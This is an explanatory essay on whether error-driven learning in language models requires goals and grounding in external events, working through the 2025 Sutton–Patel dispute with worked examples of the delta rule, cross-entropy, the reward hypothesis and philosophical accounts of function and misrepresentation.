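# Whether learning from prediction error requires goals and grounding in external events

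## Prediction error, goals and the 2025 dispute over language models

Learning from prediction error means predicting something, observing what happens, and correcting oneself by an amount that depends on the difference between the two, called the prediction error. The learner may be an animal, a person or a computer program. Psychologists use the idea to explain how a dog comes to expect food when it hears a bell. Engineers have used it in signal processing and control for decades. Companies train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by applying a version of it to text.

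In September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Richard Sutton*, an interview that started a public dispute over whether that version amounts to real learning. Sutton is a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and he won the 2024 Turing Award. He held that language models have no goal, so nothing they say can be right or wrong, and that they predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. Judging either objection requires knowing what an error-driven learner does, and the simplest case takes one line of arithmetic.

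### The delta rule

Suppose a program estimates the chance of rain on days when the sky looks a certain way. Its current estimate is 0.2. Then it rains. Write rain as 1 and a dry day as 0, and the prediction error is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. One wet day is weak evidence, so the program moves only part of the way towards 1. The fraction that it moves is the step size. With a step size of 0.1,

new estimate = 0.2 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.28.

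A second wet day would raise the estimate to 0.352, and a dry one would lower it to 0.252. Over many such days, the estimate stays near the fraction that are wet. A larger step size makes it respond faster to recent weather but also fluctuate more.

This is the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, sets out the general form, for a prediction that is a weighted sum of several measurements (air pressure and humidity, say). Each measurement has its own weight, a number that the program can change, and after each outcome the program changes every weight by

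step size × (outcome − prediction) × measurement.

A measurement that was large that day takes a large share of the correction, and one that was zero takes none.

The formula has no term for whether the rain was welcome. A farmer who wanted rain and a wedding planner who didn't would both get 0.28 from the same program. Reward is a different quantity, a number the learner receives that measures how good an outcome was, whatever the learner had predicted. But a learner can also predict reward. A rat that expected two food pellets and gets three has a reward of three and a prediction error of one.

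Sutton's 1988 paper is mainly about a variant, temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each prediction toward the next one instead of waiting for the outcome. Suppose a forecaster says on Monday that there is a 50% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday raises it to 75%. The delta rule can't update the estimate until Saturday. On Tuesday, a temporal-difference learner can already raise its estimate for days like Monday to 52.5%, with a step size of 0.1. Earlier programs had used such methods to predict events that bear on a goal, such as rewards, penalties or the result of a game of checkers. Sutton proposed treating them more simply, as methods for predicting any event. He also counted it an advantage of prediction learning that the examples come straight from the stream of sensory input, with no teacher. His 1988 position is therefore a little hard to reconcile with what he said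 about goals in 2025.

### Predicting the next token

A language model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable weights that turns an input into an output. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In training, a program compares those probabilities with the token that actually comes next in the text.

*Polychotomizers* (Hasegawa-Johnson, 2019) defines cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of how badly a model did, as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. If a model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the second one occurs, the loss is −ln 0.25, or 1.39 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The loss would have been 0.69 nats if the model had given the second token a probability of 0.5, and zero if it had been certain of that token.

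The network does not produce probabilities directly. It produces a raw score for each token, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. A little calculus then shows how the loss changes as each score rises. The answer is the vector of probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the token that occurred and 0 for the rest:

(0.5, 0.25, 0.25) − (0, 1, 0) = (0.5, −0.75, 0.25).

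Training moves the scores the opposite way, raising the second token's score and lowering the other two. The first token's score falls furthest because the model had given that token the highest probability. A step of 0.1 applied directly to the scores would raise the second token's probability from 0.25 to about 0.27. In a real network, training uses the same error to adjust the weights, possibly billions of them, that produce the scores.

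Jacob Jackson points out that this makes cross-entropy behave just like squared error, with the slope in both cases equal to the model's output minus the desired output. This is the delta rule's error with the sign reversed. So language models do learn from prediction error in the formal sense, and the dispute cannot be about that. The difference is in the desired output, which is set by the weather for the rain program and by what somebody wrote for the language model. If the writer got the weather wrong, training pushes the language model towards the mistake.

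### Training stages, weights and context

Developers train a language model in several stages, and the arguments of 2025 apply to them unequally.

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the text. It repeats the procedure just described over an enormous collection of documents. Lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) call it self-supervised, because the text supplies the correct next word, so nobody has to label anything.

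Imitation learning means learning to do what a demonstrator did in the same situation. Pretraining fits this description, with the writers of the text as demonstrators. Developers usually add a shorter round of imitation learning on example answers, which people write or select to show how a helpful assistant would reply.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answer and receives a reward, and the training procedure makes answers that earn high rewards more likely. In reinforcement learning from human ratings, people compare or grade the model's answers. Developers typically train a second network to predict those judgements and use its predictions as the reward. In reinforcement learning from checkable answers, a program computes the reward by checking, for example, whether the final number matches the known solution or whether the code passes its tests.

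All of these stages change the weights, which then usually stay fixed while people use the model. The context, which is the text available to the model at that moment, does change during use. If a user tells a chatbot on the first line that their sister is allergic to nuts, it may leave the almonds out of a recipe fifty lines later. This change in behaviour without any change in the weights is called in-context learning. The chatbot won't have the fact in a new conversation unless another program has saved it and adds it to the context.

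Continual learning is learning that goes on throughout use and preserves what was learned before. Sutton thinks the adjective is redundant. "All learning is continual," he said in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 conversation about Oak Lab, the company he had just founded with Javed, his former student. Javed granted that new context changes a model's state and that the model can use it to make its next prediction, but he did not accept this as a substitute for changing the weights. He also said that the obvious method, updating the whole network on each new example, damages what the network has already learned. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

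### The exchange between Sutton and Patel

In the interview, Sutton adopted the definition of intelligence given by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward. Sutton argued that nothing in a language model's set-up makes any of its replies in a conversation right, so it gets no feedback to continue learning from. He also argued that it does not really predict what will happen. Patel objected that one can ask a model what the user is likely to say next. Sutton agreed that it would answer well, but said that it would not be surprised if the user then said something else, by which he meant that it would not adjust. He wanted AI to start from experience, by trying things and seeing what follows. He accepted that one could in principle start with human knowledge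 and add experience later. In practice, he said, this had always worked badly, because researchers got locked into the human knowledge and lost to methods that made better use of computing power.

Patel answered on 4 October 2025, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He mainly disputed Sutton's view that imitation and reinforcement learning are opposites. He described imitation as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, in which the model guesses the next token and gets a reward in proportion to how well it did. He accepted that this teaches a model what people say, but argued that it also gives the model a starting point for learning from real tests. He pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and written whole working applications after reinforcement learning, which in his view they could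 not have done from scratch. He cited the precedent of AlphaGo, a Go program that learned first from human games and still became superhuman, although its successor AlphaZero did without them and was stronger. He conceded more on continual learning, writing that models learn almost nothing from all the computation spent on running them and need far more data than people do. He suspected that some fairly simple addition, such as letting a model call for its own fine-tuning, might fix this, since in-context learning had already emerged without anyone designing it.

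The claim that imitation is short reinforcement learning is only half right, as the three-token example shows. If a reinforcement learner produced the first token and received a reward of zero, it would have grounds to make that token less likely, but no information about which of the other two was better. The imitator is given the correct token, and its error of −0.75 applies to that token's score. Patel's remarks on efficiency depend on this difference. He noted that a reward at the end of an episode carries only a handful of bits, though the episode may run to tens of thousands of tokens. His practical point that imitation can supply abilities for a later stage of reinforcement learning to test still holds, whatever one calls the first stage.

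### Two questions that the interview runs together

In one reply during the interview, Sutton moved from an objection about events to one about goals. Patel had asked whether next-token prediction was a prediction about what comes next, with the model updating on surprise. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, which is an action, not what the world will give back in response. He then returned to the lack of a goal. When Patel proposed next-token prediction as the goal, Sutton answered that it was not a "substantive goal", since predicting tokens does not influence them.

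But predicting rain does not influence rain either. If a system had to influence what it predicts in order to learn, the weather forecaster whom Sutton used as an example of a learner in his 1988 paper would not be one. The remark can only be relevant to whether the system has a goal, not to whether it learns or what it learns from.

One question is whether error-driven learning needs a goal, a standard by which some outputs or actions count as better than others. Another is whether it needs observed events, so that predictions are corrected by what happened rather than by what somebody would have said about it. The interview does not clearly separate them, partly because Sutton uses "ground truth" for both the reward that follows an action and the event that a prediction is about.

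A system can satisfy either condition, having a goal or learning from external events, without the other. The rain program learns from events but does not aim to change the weather. Similarly, a language model could forecast inflation and be corrected against the published figures without aiming to change inflation. Conversely, a program that searches for mathematical proofs and gets a reward whenever a proof checker accepts one has a goal in a fairly full sense. Sutton said that systems that do mathematics are in some way given the goal of finding the proof. Yet he distinguished them from systems that model the physical world, because the consequences of actions in the empirical world have to be learned. The checker's verdict is a kind of observation, but it follows from the rules of logic and would be the same whatever the physical world were like.

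Patel's Olympiad example is good evidence that a language model can learn under a goal, but it has little bearing on the question of grounding in external events. His coding example is more relevant to that question, since a program that crashes has done something on a real machine. Reinforcement learning from human ratings also supplies a standard, that of the raters, but the truth of an answer affects training only as far as the raters can judge it. A commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast's site was puzzled that the interview had skipped this stage altogether.

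Sutton's own design for an agent also separates having a goal from learning from external events. The agent has a policy that chooses actions, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a perception component, and a model of what will follow from each action. Sutton told Patel that the agent learns this model by doing things and seeing what happens, not from reward. His demand for a goal is therefore compatible with reward-free prediction learning if it applies only to choosing actions, but it conflicts with his own account of how an agent comes to know its world if it applies to all learning. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* went further and argued that systems can become intelligent by reducing prediction error alone, with no reward.

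It also matters whose goal it is. Engineers impose the cross-entropy loss on the model as a standard, and they count a low loss as better whether or not anything inside the network represents that standard. Another comment on the same post took McCarthy's definition broadly, saying that the goals need not be the intelligent agent's own, since one can conceive of an intelligent servant. If so, a standard held by engineers or raters could serve as the goal Sutton requires, provided the learner receives it as feedback.

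## The argument that only a goal makes behaviour right or wrong

Sutton made his case about goals in pieces, over the first thirteen minutes of his conversation with Patel. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. A system that goes on learning needs some signal, during its normal life, of what the right thing to do was.
2. Only a goal makes one action right and another wrong.
3. Language models have no goal.
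4. Therefore nothing that happens in use can show a language model that it did the wrong thing.
5. A prior is a first belief about some truth, which later evidence can correct.
6. Therefore what a language model has picked up from human text is not a prior.

Steps 4 and 6 are conclusions, and the rest are premises. Patel prompted step 6 by suggesting that imitation gives models a good prior, by which he meant a starting point sensible enough that they get some answers right and can then learn from rewards.

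Suppose a chatbot recommends a hotel and the traveller comes back to complain about the noise. The complaint is evidence that the chatbot should have recommended somewhere else if its goal is to please travellers, but is just more text if it has no goal. The intuition behind the argument is sound for actions, but Sutton extends it too far, and the premise that language models have no goal is also flawed.

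### McCarthy's definition of intelligence

Sutton takes the central role of goals from McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" (*What is Artificial Intelligence?*, 2007). "Computational part" excludes strength, money and luck. If two people want to get a piano up a staircase, being stronger helps, but the definition counts only the ability to work out how to turn the piano on the landing.

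Sutton concluded that a system without goals is merely behaving and is not intelligent. McCarthy was less strict. He wrote that people, many animals and some machines have intelligence of different kinds and degrees, and that whether a machine is intelligent is not a yes-or-no question. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), a conversation with the cognitive scientist Stephen José Hanson, Sutton also said that intelligence comes in degrees. McCarthy thought that a machine able to pass for a human under questioning should certainly count as intelligent, although an intelligent machine might fail this test. His view counts against using his definition to dismiss systems because they mimic people. Sutton could answer that passing the test is evidence of an ability to achieve goals, not a substitute for it.

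The definition leaves open what a goal is and how anyone could tell whether a system has one. In a 2016 essay, which Matuschak summarises in *Rich Sutton*, Sutton borrowed an answer from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system has a goal when an observer finds it useful to think of it as having one. Someone who lives in a house does best to think of the thermostat as trying to keep the rooms at 20 degrees, while a technician repairing it does better to think about the switch and the wiring. Sutton returned to the idea in a 2020 commentary where, according to a reader's summary, *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, he counted a system as goal-achieving if outcomes are a more useful guide to it than mechanisms. Even a thermostat can have a goal by this standard, so it is surprising that in 2025 he flatly denied that language models have one.

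### The reward hypothesis and its conditions

In reinforcement learning, a goal is expressed as a reward, and Sutton told Patel that the right thing to do is whatever brings reward. This view rests on his reward hypothesis, that everything people mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if both this hypothesis and McCarthy's definition are accepted, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

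They then worked out when the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. The ranking also covers gambles, such as an even chance of one history or another. A reward that depends only on the latest step can express the goal if and only if the ranking meets five conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options, the ranking puts one above the other or puts them level.
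- Transitivity: if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.
- Independence: if A ranks above B, then a coin toss between A and C ranks above the same toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C ranks level with B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor for that step, which lies between 0 and 1.

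All but the last come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Those four already guarantee a reward of a sort, since one can give each step a reward equal to the amount by which it raised the value of the history so far. But computing that reward may take a perfect memory of everything that has happened. Temporal γ-indifference removes the need for memory. The value of a history is then

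reward for its first step + discount × value of the rest,

where the discount is the fixed factor for that step. With a discount of 0.9 throughout, rewards of 2, 0 and 5 make a history worth 2 + 0.9 × (0 + 0.9 × 5) = 6.05.

Some ordinary aims fail these conditions. Suppose a guard works Monday and Tuesday nights and must take the left route on one night and the right route on the other, in either order. On Tuesday, the guard should earn more for taking the route not taken on Monday. A reward that depends only on Tuesday's route can't do this. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proved that such inexpressible tasks exist, and Bowling and colleagues traced failures of this kind to temporal γ-indifference. Including Monday's route in the guard's observation on Tuesday easily fixes the problem here.

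Limits cause a different problem, because they can make a ranking violate independence. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as it can while keeping average emissions at or below 10 units a day. Plan A earns 50 and emits 10. Plan B earns 80 and emits 15, which is over the limit, so the company prefers A. Plan C earns 20 and emits nothing. Now suppose the company tosses a coin each morning to choose between two plans. A toss between A and C earns 35 on average and emits 5, while a toss between B and C earns 50 and emits 7.5. Both are within the limit, so the company prefers the toss between B and C, even though it prefers A to B.

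Skalse and Abate, in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, regard goals with several objectives, or with an aversion to risk, as refutations of the hypothesis. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the hypothesis as a useful organising idea, but one that requires anyone who accepts it to give up goals whose parts cannot be compared. Bowling and colleagues, who mention justice and mercy as a possible example of such parts, neither affirm nor reject the hypothesis. The disagreement is partly over whether a ranking that breaks the conditions should be called a goal, which a proof cannot settle.

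Sutton's argument still holds despite these objections because it requires a weaker claim than the reward hypothesis. A limit on emissions, for example, makes some plans wrong even if no single reward can express that limit. Sutton has to give up only the claim that the right action is always the one that brings the most reward.

A second result in the same paper is less favourable to Sutton. Bowling and colleagues show that their theorem still holds, with small changes, when the preferences belong to a designer who observes what happens and sends rewards to a learning agent. The agent therefore doesn't have to hold the preferences that its rewards express. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, likewise treat reward as a notation for preferences. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and doubling every reward would leave the goal unchanged. If designers' preferences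 suffice for reinforcement learning in general, Sutton can't rule out a language model's goal merely because it came from the developers. The five conditions also don't require a goal to concern changes in the outside world, as Sutton requires of "substantive" goals.

### Prediction without a goal

Sutton's argument relies heavily on the words "right" and "truth". It concerns right actions up to step 4 and true beliefs from step 5 on, but a belief can be true or false without any action being right or wrong. The rain program's first estimate of 0.2 was a prior in the full sense, and wet days corrected it even though the program had no goal for the weather.

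Sutton more or less said so himself. He told Patel that there was no truth for a language model's prior to be about, then in the same reply turned to "an even simpler case", making a model of the world. There, he said, you predict, you see what happens, and you have ground truth. Later he described an agent's knowledge as statements about its stream of experience, such as which events follow which. The agent can therefore test these statements against the stream and keep learning. Its transition model is knowledge of this kind, learned from what follows its actions and not from reward.

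This concession means that the first premise is false if it covers all continual learning, because a learner can also keep learning from a signal of what happened. The premise has to be limited to learning what to do.

Reward still has a part in Sutton's account of how an agent learns about its world. He told AIhub that reward is enough to specify the problem but not to solve it, and that an agent needs a model to get reward. For example, a robot that receives a reward for every parcel it delivers in an office building may learn that the lift takes ninety seconds on Monday mornings. The reward explains why it learned about the lift instead of the pattern on the carpet. But the robot checks its prediction of ninety seconds against the lift's arrival, not against the reward.

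So Sutton can't conclude that a language model has no prior about the world just because it has no goal. He also needs his separate claim that such a model predicts only what people would say. He can still maintain that a system that only predicts isn't intelligent, since McCarthy's definition requires the ability to achieve goals. But that is a dispute about the word "intelligent", and a system that doesn't meet the definition may still learn.

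### Do language models have goals?

Sutton's denial is plausible for a model that has only been pretrained. Suppose such a model continues the record of a chess game between two beginners. If it has learned its task well, it will produce the sort of moves beginners make. An observer who assumed it was trying to win would predict its moves badly, so by Sutton's own test, the outcome "wins at chess" is not a useful guide to this system.

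Reinforcement learning changes that. If developers reward a model for winning, or for code that passes its tests, the rewards make some outputs better than others in the way Sutton requires. He told Patel that the reward function is arbitrary. It may be winning for a chess player and something to do with getting nuts for a squirrel. He would also include a component for increasing one's understanding of the environment. If rewards can be that arbitrary, passing a test suite seems to qualify.

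A standard can shape behaviour after the signals based on it have stopped, so the end of rewards after training doesn't show that the model has no goal when people use it. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) separates a terminal goal, which operates across generations, from the instrumental goals that serve it within a lifetime, such as a bacterium's movement along a chemical trail. The bacterium follows the trail without any signal from the terminal goal.

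For Abel and Ho, one mark of goal-directed behaviour, though not a strict definition, is that the goal combines with new knowledge to change what the agent does. A runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps will add stretching to the routine. A coding system does something similar when it reads in an error message that a library is missing and then installs the library or finds another. A programmer can predict what the system will do next more easily from the tests it has to pass than from its billions of weights, so it has a goal by Sutton's 2016 standard.

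A goal isn't enough for learning, though, and here Sutton has a better point than the one he made. A thermostat has a goal by the same standard but never learns. A chess program with fixed weights is an even clearer case. Winning defines which of its moves were good, but it can keep losing to the same trap for years because it has no procedure that uses the result of a game to change the program.

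Most language models in use are in the same position as that chess program. The noisy hotel was a bad recommendation by the traveller's standard, and probably by the developer's too. If the traveller complains, the model may suggest a quieter place in its next reply, but unless its weights change, it may recommend the noisy hotel to the next traveller. The fixed weights are enough to explain the repeated mistake, without the premise that the model has no goal.

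Developers could also close the gap in principle. Javed told Sequoia Capital that the company behind Cursor, a code editor, collects data from the many people who use its autocomplete model and then updates the model's weights. He accepted this as continual learning, although a poor form of it, because a person who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's data. Step 4 is therefore false as a claim about what language models can do, though it is roughly accurate as a description of how most companies run them.

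### Sutton's reply about mathematics

In response to the Olympiad results, Sutton granted that systems that do mathematics have a goal, but he distinguished them from systems that have to learn how the empirical world works. He told Patel that mathematics is more like standard planning.

In 2026 he explained the difference more fully to Sequoia Capital. In Go, everyone knows what a move does to the board. In mathematics, Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, determines which state of the proof each step leads to. A program can plan in such domains because somebody has already supplied the transition model. Sutton said that AI still lacked systems that learn a model and then plan with it, though he allowed that there might be a counterexample. Google DeepMind's MuZero is an obvious candidate, since it learned a model of each game it played and planned with it. Javed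 narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions the system has discovered itself. He meant something more like thinking of a journey as a flight and a taxi ride than predicting the next millisecond.

The reply explains well why success at the Olympiad is poor evidence that a model can learn how the physical world responds to it. But it also concedes that a language model can have a goal, so the objection is now a different one, about events rather than goals.

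It also makes mathematics sound easier than it is. A program that can list every legal move in Go still has to learn which moves are good. Sutton himself told AIhub in 2021 that this was what changed inside AlphaGo, which acquired a sense of whether it was winning and what to play. A model rewarded for correct proofs has to acquire something similar, because nobody can check every possible line of reasoning. So even in mathematics, where the transitions are known, rewards teach the model which actions are better, which language models supposedly could not learn.

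### The dispute over priors

Patel thought the argument about whether pretraining gives a "true" model of the world was largely semantic. He cared about whether pretraining helps a system start learning from real tests. He borrowed a comparison between pretraining data and fossil fuels from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Fossil fuels will run out, but nobody could have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels, and burning them did not lead civilisation to a dead end.

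A reward may be useless without some such start. Suppose, for example, that a problem has one correct answer, ten tokens long, and the vocabulary contains 50,000 tokens. An untrained network that picks tokens at random has a chance of about 1 in 10⁴⁷ of producing the answer. Its rewards would all be zero, which provides no information about how to change the network. If pretraining raises the chance to 1 in 100, a thousand attempts will yield about ten successes, and the training procedure can make whatever led to them more likely.

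AlphaGo, which started from human games, and its stronger successor AlphaZero, which did without them, fit this explanation well, although Sutton and Patel each took them as support for his own side. Sutton told Patel that the improvement came from leaving out human knowledge and learning from experience. Patel later replied that at a large enough scale human data is no longer much help, rather than harmful. But in Go, even when both players move at random, one of them wins, so a system gets a useful signal from the start. Typing at random does not produce a valid proof, so it gives no such signal. AlphaZero's success is therefore weak evidence about whether a system could learn to prove theorems or write software without prior knowledge from people.

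Sutton could answer that no child starts with Olympiad problems either. A learner could begin with things it achieves by accident and build up from there. He described to Patel how a value function helps with distant goals. For example, a chess player who takes a piece becomes more confident of winning, and that rise in confidence reinforces the move long before the game ends. This is a reasonable plan for learning without human text, but it doesn't show that starting with human text is a mistake.

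Sutton's own conditions for prior knowledge support Patel's view that pretraining provides a prior. Sutton said that people can supply prior knowledge about the right thing to do in reinforcement learning because there is a definition of right to check it against. When developers add a reward to a pretrained model, they supply that definition. The model's existing tendencies then become first guesses about what will earn the reward, even though the definition came after them. Similarly, someone who reads about Lisbon's trams for pleasure and years later needs to catch one can use what they remember as a prior about how to get across the city.

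Sutton also warned Patel that researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it, though he admitted that he was speculating about the reason. He was applying the lesson of his 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", to language models. The essay holds that general methods able to use ever more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. This claim about history may be a good reason to bet against language models, but it can't support step 6. If the knowledge were not a prior for anything, researchers wouldn't get the early successes that tempt them to stay with it.

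By 2026 he was making the point in a way that is hard to reconcile with step 6. He told Sequoia Capital that there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge and that it need not conflict with learning in principle, although "in practice they have been enemies". He also asked what keeps a system's knowledge correct. In a language model, he said, people had done it by checking the model during the later stages of training and then freezing it. That answer assumes that the model's knowledge can be correct or incorrect. He now objects that the checking stops, which is a much stronger objection than saying there was never anything to check.

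He also wants priors for his own machines. In both interviews he looked forward to copying a trained agent so that the next one would not have to start again, as every child does. Javed said that any amount of pretraining was fine and the big disagreement was over what happens afterwards. But he gave a technical reason for not starting with today's language models. The algorithms that he and Sutton favour learn how to learn while acquiring knowledge, so he doubted that they could be added to a finished model. If he is right, developers would have to train a new model from scratch, though it could still learn from human text. Oak Lab had not yet built such a system, so this is still a prediction.

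### The charge of essentialism

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accused Sutton of a form of essentialism. In his view, people say that language models can never do some impressive thing because they lack some property, and keep saying so even after others point to models doing the thing and often showing the property too. He granted that an architecture built on continual learning from real interaction might turn out to be better.

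Sutton has a fair answer about learning during use. Whether a system's weights change in response to what happens to it is a fact about how it works, and it has observable consequences. For example, a model that does not retain what it learned in yesterday's conversation will need to be told again today. Sutton also grants that language models perform well. In the Sequoia Capital conversation, he called them an amazing scientific breakthrough and estimated that the skilled use of language makes up perhaps a quarter of intelligence.

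The charge does fit what he said about goals. He had argued for years that whether a system has a goal depends on how an observer can best understand it, and that intelligence is a matter of degree. In the 2025 interview he treated language models as simply lacking both, and he set mathematics aside as different when it came up as a case where a model did have a goal. To be consistent, he would have to consider how goal-directed each trained model is and at which tasks, and the answer would change as developers trained their models with more rewards.

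## Whether reducing prediction error can itself be a goal

Sutton rejected Patel's suggestion that next-token prediction is a language model's goal, saying that a system can't have a goal if it is "just sitting there predicting". Whether he was right depends on what "goal" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

The word "goal" can refer to a training objective, the quantity that a training procedure raises or lowers, such as cross-entropy loss. It can also refer to a function, as when we say that a heart is for pumping blood. Something acquires a function through its history, when its effects explain why it survived natural selection or why a learner kept it. People also use "goal" for an aim that a system represents and acts on, as when a thirsty person thinks of a glass of water and goes to the kitchen to get one.

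A system can have a function, a represented aim or a training objective without having the other two. A heart has a function but no aims, and somebody who sets out to visit every lighthouse in Scotland has an aim that neither evolution nor a designer gave them. When pretraining begins, a language model already has a training objective, but its random weights have no function because learning has not yet shaped them. Patel's suggestion is plainly true if "goal" means the training objective, but Sutton seems to have been asking about a represented aim.

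### What makes a prediction wrong

The difference between two numbers is an error only if one of them is a prediction of the other. If a house is number 12 and the temperature outside is 9 degrees, the difference of 3 isn't an error.

Correlation isn't enough to make reducing prediction error a goal, because it doesn't determine what counts as a mistake. Suppose a bird's visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view, and a red bead of the same size produces the same state. Someone who knows only the statistics can say that the state indicates a pellet or a bead, so the bird has made no mistake about the bead. Any other mistake can be explained away by adding its cause to the list of things the state indicates.

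In the 1980s the philosophers Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan each argued that a state can misrepresent only if it has a function. For Dretske, a bird's internal state acquires the function of indicating red pellets when the bird learns to peck on entering that state, partly because the state occurred when there were pellets, which were good to eat. If a bead then triggers the state, the state fails to perform its function. Millikan looked instead at how an animal uses the state. Pecking helped the bird only when there was food in front of it, so the state is correct only when there is food. She also pointed out that things often fail to perform their functions; hardly any sperm fertilise an egg, for example. A rabbit's alarm may likewise be false nine times out of ten and still be an alarm about predators.

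Philosophers call this approach teleosemantics. It has the odd consequence that if a perfect copy of an adult human formed by chance in a swamp, none of its states could at first be mistaken about anything, because the copy would have no history. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, accepts that the copy would not immediately be an agent either. Anyone who finds these conclusions absurd will want a different account of error, but the objection matters little for trained networks, which all have a history.

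Butlin compares training to natural selection because training preserves the combinations of weights that have the right effects and changes the rest. But not everything that lasts because of its effects has a function. A leak in a gas hose may last because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in treating learning from feedback as a source of functions because, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that reliably bring about outcomes.

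If this is right, an error signal needs a function but not a represented aim. The rain program's estimate is about rain because the designer built the program to track the weather and the delta rule keeps adjusting the estimate to do so. In a language model, the training objective shapes the weights and so gives them the function of predicting text. Sutton was right that something has to make an output right or wrong, but for predictions a function is enough to do that.

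### Functions and goals in machine learning

Dretske thought that learning of this kind also turns behaviour into action. On his account, the bird's pecking is an action because three conditions hold:

- The bird has an internal state that goes with red pellets.
- It has learned to peck when it is in that state.
- It learned this partly because the state goes with red pellets.

A thermostat has an internal state that varies with the temperature, but it has learned nothing, so on Dretske's view switching on the heating is not an action. Daniel Dennett objected that it isn't clear why the connection has to come from learning rather than evolution or design. Dretske concluded in 1993 that the learning requirement made genuine artificial intelligence impossible, because nothing artificial could be a product of learning.

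Butlin accepts the learning requirement for the sake of argument but thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. His counterexample is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In training, a program shows it a picture, compares its output with the correct label and adjusts the weights. AlexNet develops a pattern of activity that correlates with pandas, and training preserves the pattern's link to the label "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all of Dretske's conditions. Yet it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything, although it has the function of classifying pictures, much as a heart has the function of pumping blood.

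Butlin argues that AlexNet lacks a goal because its outputs make no difference to what it sees next, and its training takes no account of any such difference. He contrasts it with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning. DQN estimates how much reward will eventually follow from each action and corrects the estimate by

reward + discount × estimate for the best next action − current estimate.

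Suppose a program playing such a game has time to take either a coin worth 1 point or a key worth nothing, and the key opens a door to a prize worth 10. All the estimates start at zero, the discount is 0.9 and the step size is 0.5. The first time the program happens to take the key and open the door, the error for the key is zero and the error for the door is 10, which raises the door's estimate to 5. The next time it takes the key, the error for the key is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the key's estimate rises to 2.25. The coin's estimate can never exceed 1, so the program now takes the key for the prize it leads to.

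For Butlin, a system has a goal if it learned its outputs through a process that is sensitive to their later benefits. Such a goal comes from a history of learning, as a function can, but it belongs to the whole system rather than to a part of it. The system does not have to represent the goal, and Butlin says explicitly that he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

The key also shows that a program can learn from a prediction error without acting to reduce it. Opening the door produced the largest error in the game, so a program that chose its actions to avoid errors would have left the door shut.

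### Imitation as one-token reinforcement learning

Patel claims that imitation is reinforcement learning with one-token episodes, which suggests that a pretrained model has the same kind of goal as DQN, but with a very short horizon. Working out both updates partly supports the claim. In the earlier three-token example, the model gave the tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the second token occurred.

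Imitation raises the logarithm of the correct token's probability, which moves the three raw scores in the direction (−0.5, 0.75, −0.25).

In the reinforcement version, the model picks a token at random according to its probabilities. It gets a reward of 1 if the token matches the text and 0 if it doesn't. The basic policy-gradient method, a standard way of raising expected reward, multiplies the reward by the direction that would make the chosen token more likely. The model picks the second token a quarter of the time, and the scores then move by (−0.5, 0.75, −0.25). The rest of the time the reward is zero and the scores stay where they are. The average update is

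0.25 × (−0.5, 0.75, −0.25) = (−0.125, 0.1875, −0.0625).

Calculus gives the same result, since the expected reward is p, the probability of the correct token, and the gradient of p is p times the gradient of ln p. Many versions subtract a typical reward from each reward, so that choosing a wrong token makes that token less likely, but this leaves the average update unchanged.

So Patel was right about the direction. The difference in size is modest at a probability of 0.25 but enormous at the start of training. If an untrained model spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, the average reinforcement update is 1/50,000 of the imitation update. Imitation supplies the right token the first time, whereas with reinforcement the model would need about 50,000 guesses to find it once.

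Klein (2020) describes the same trade-off in *Predictive Processing*, an unpublished letter about theories of the brain. If an error signal carries only a yes or a no, the brain has to try one guess after another. If it carries the full difference between the guess and the truth, the brain might as well have sent the truth. Pretraining does give the model the correct answer, because the text already exists.

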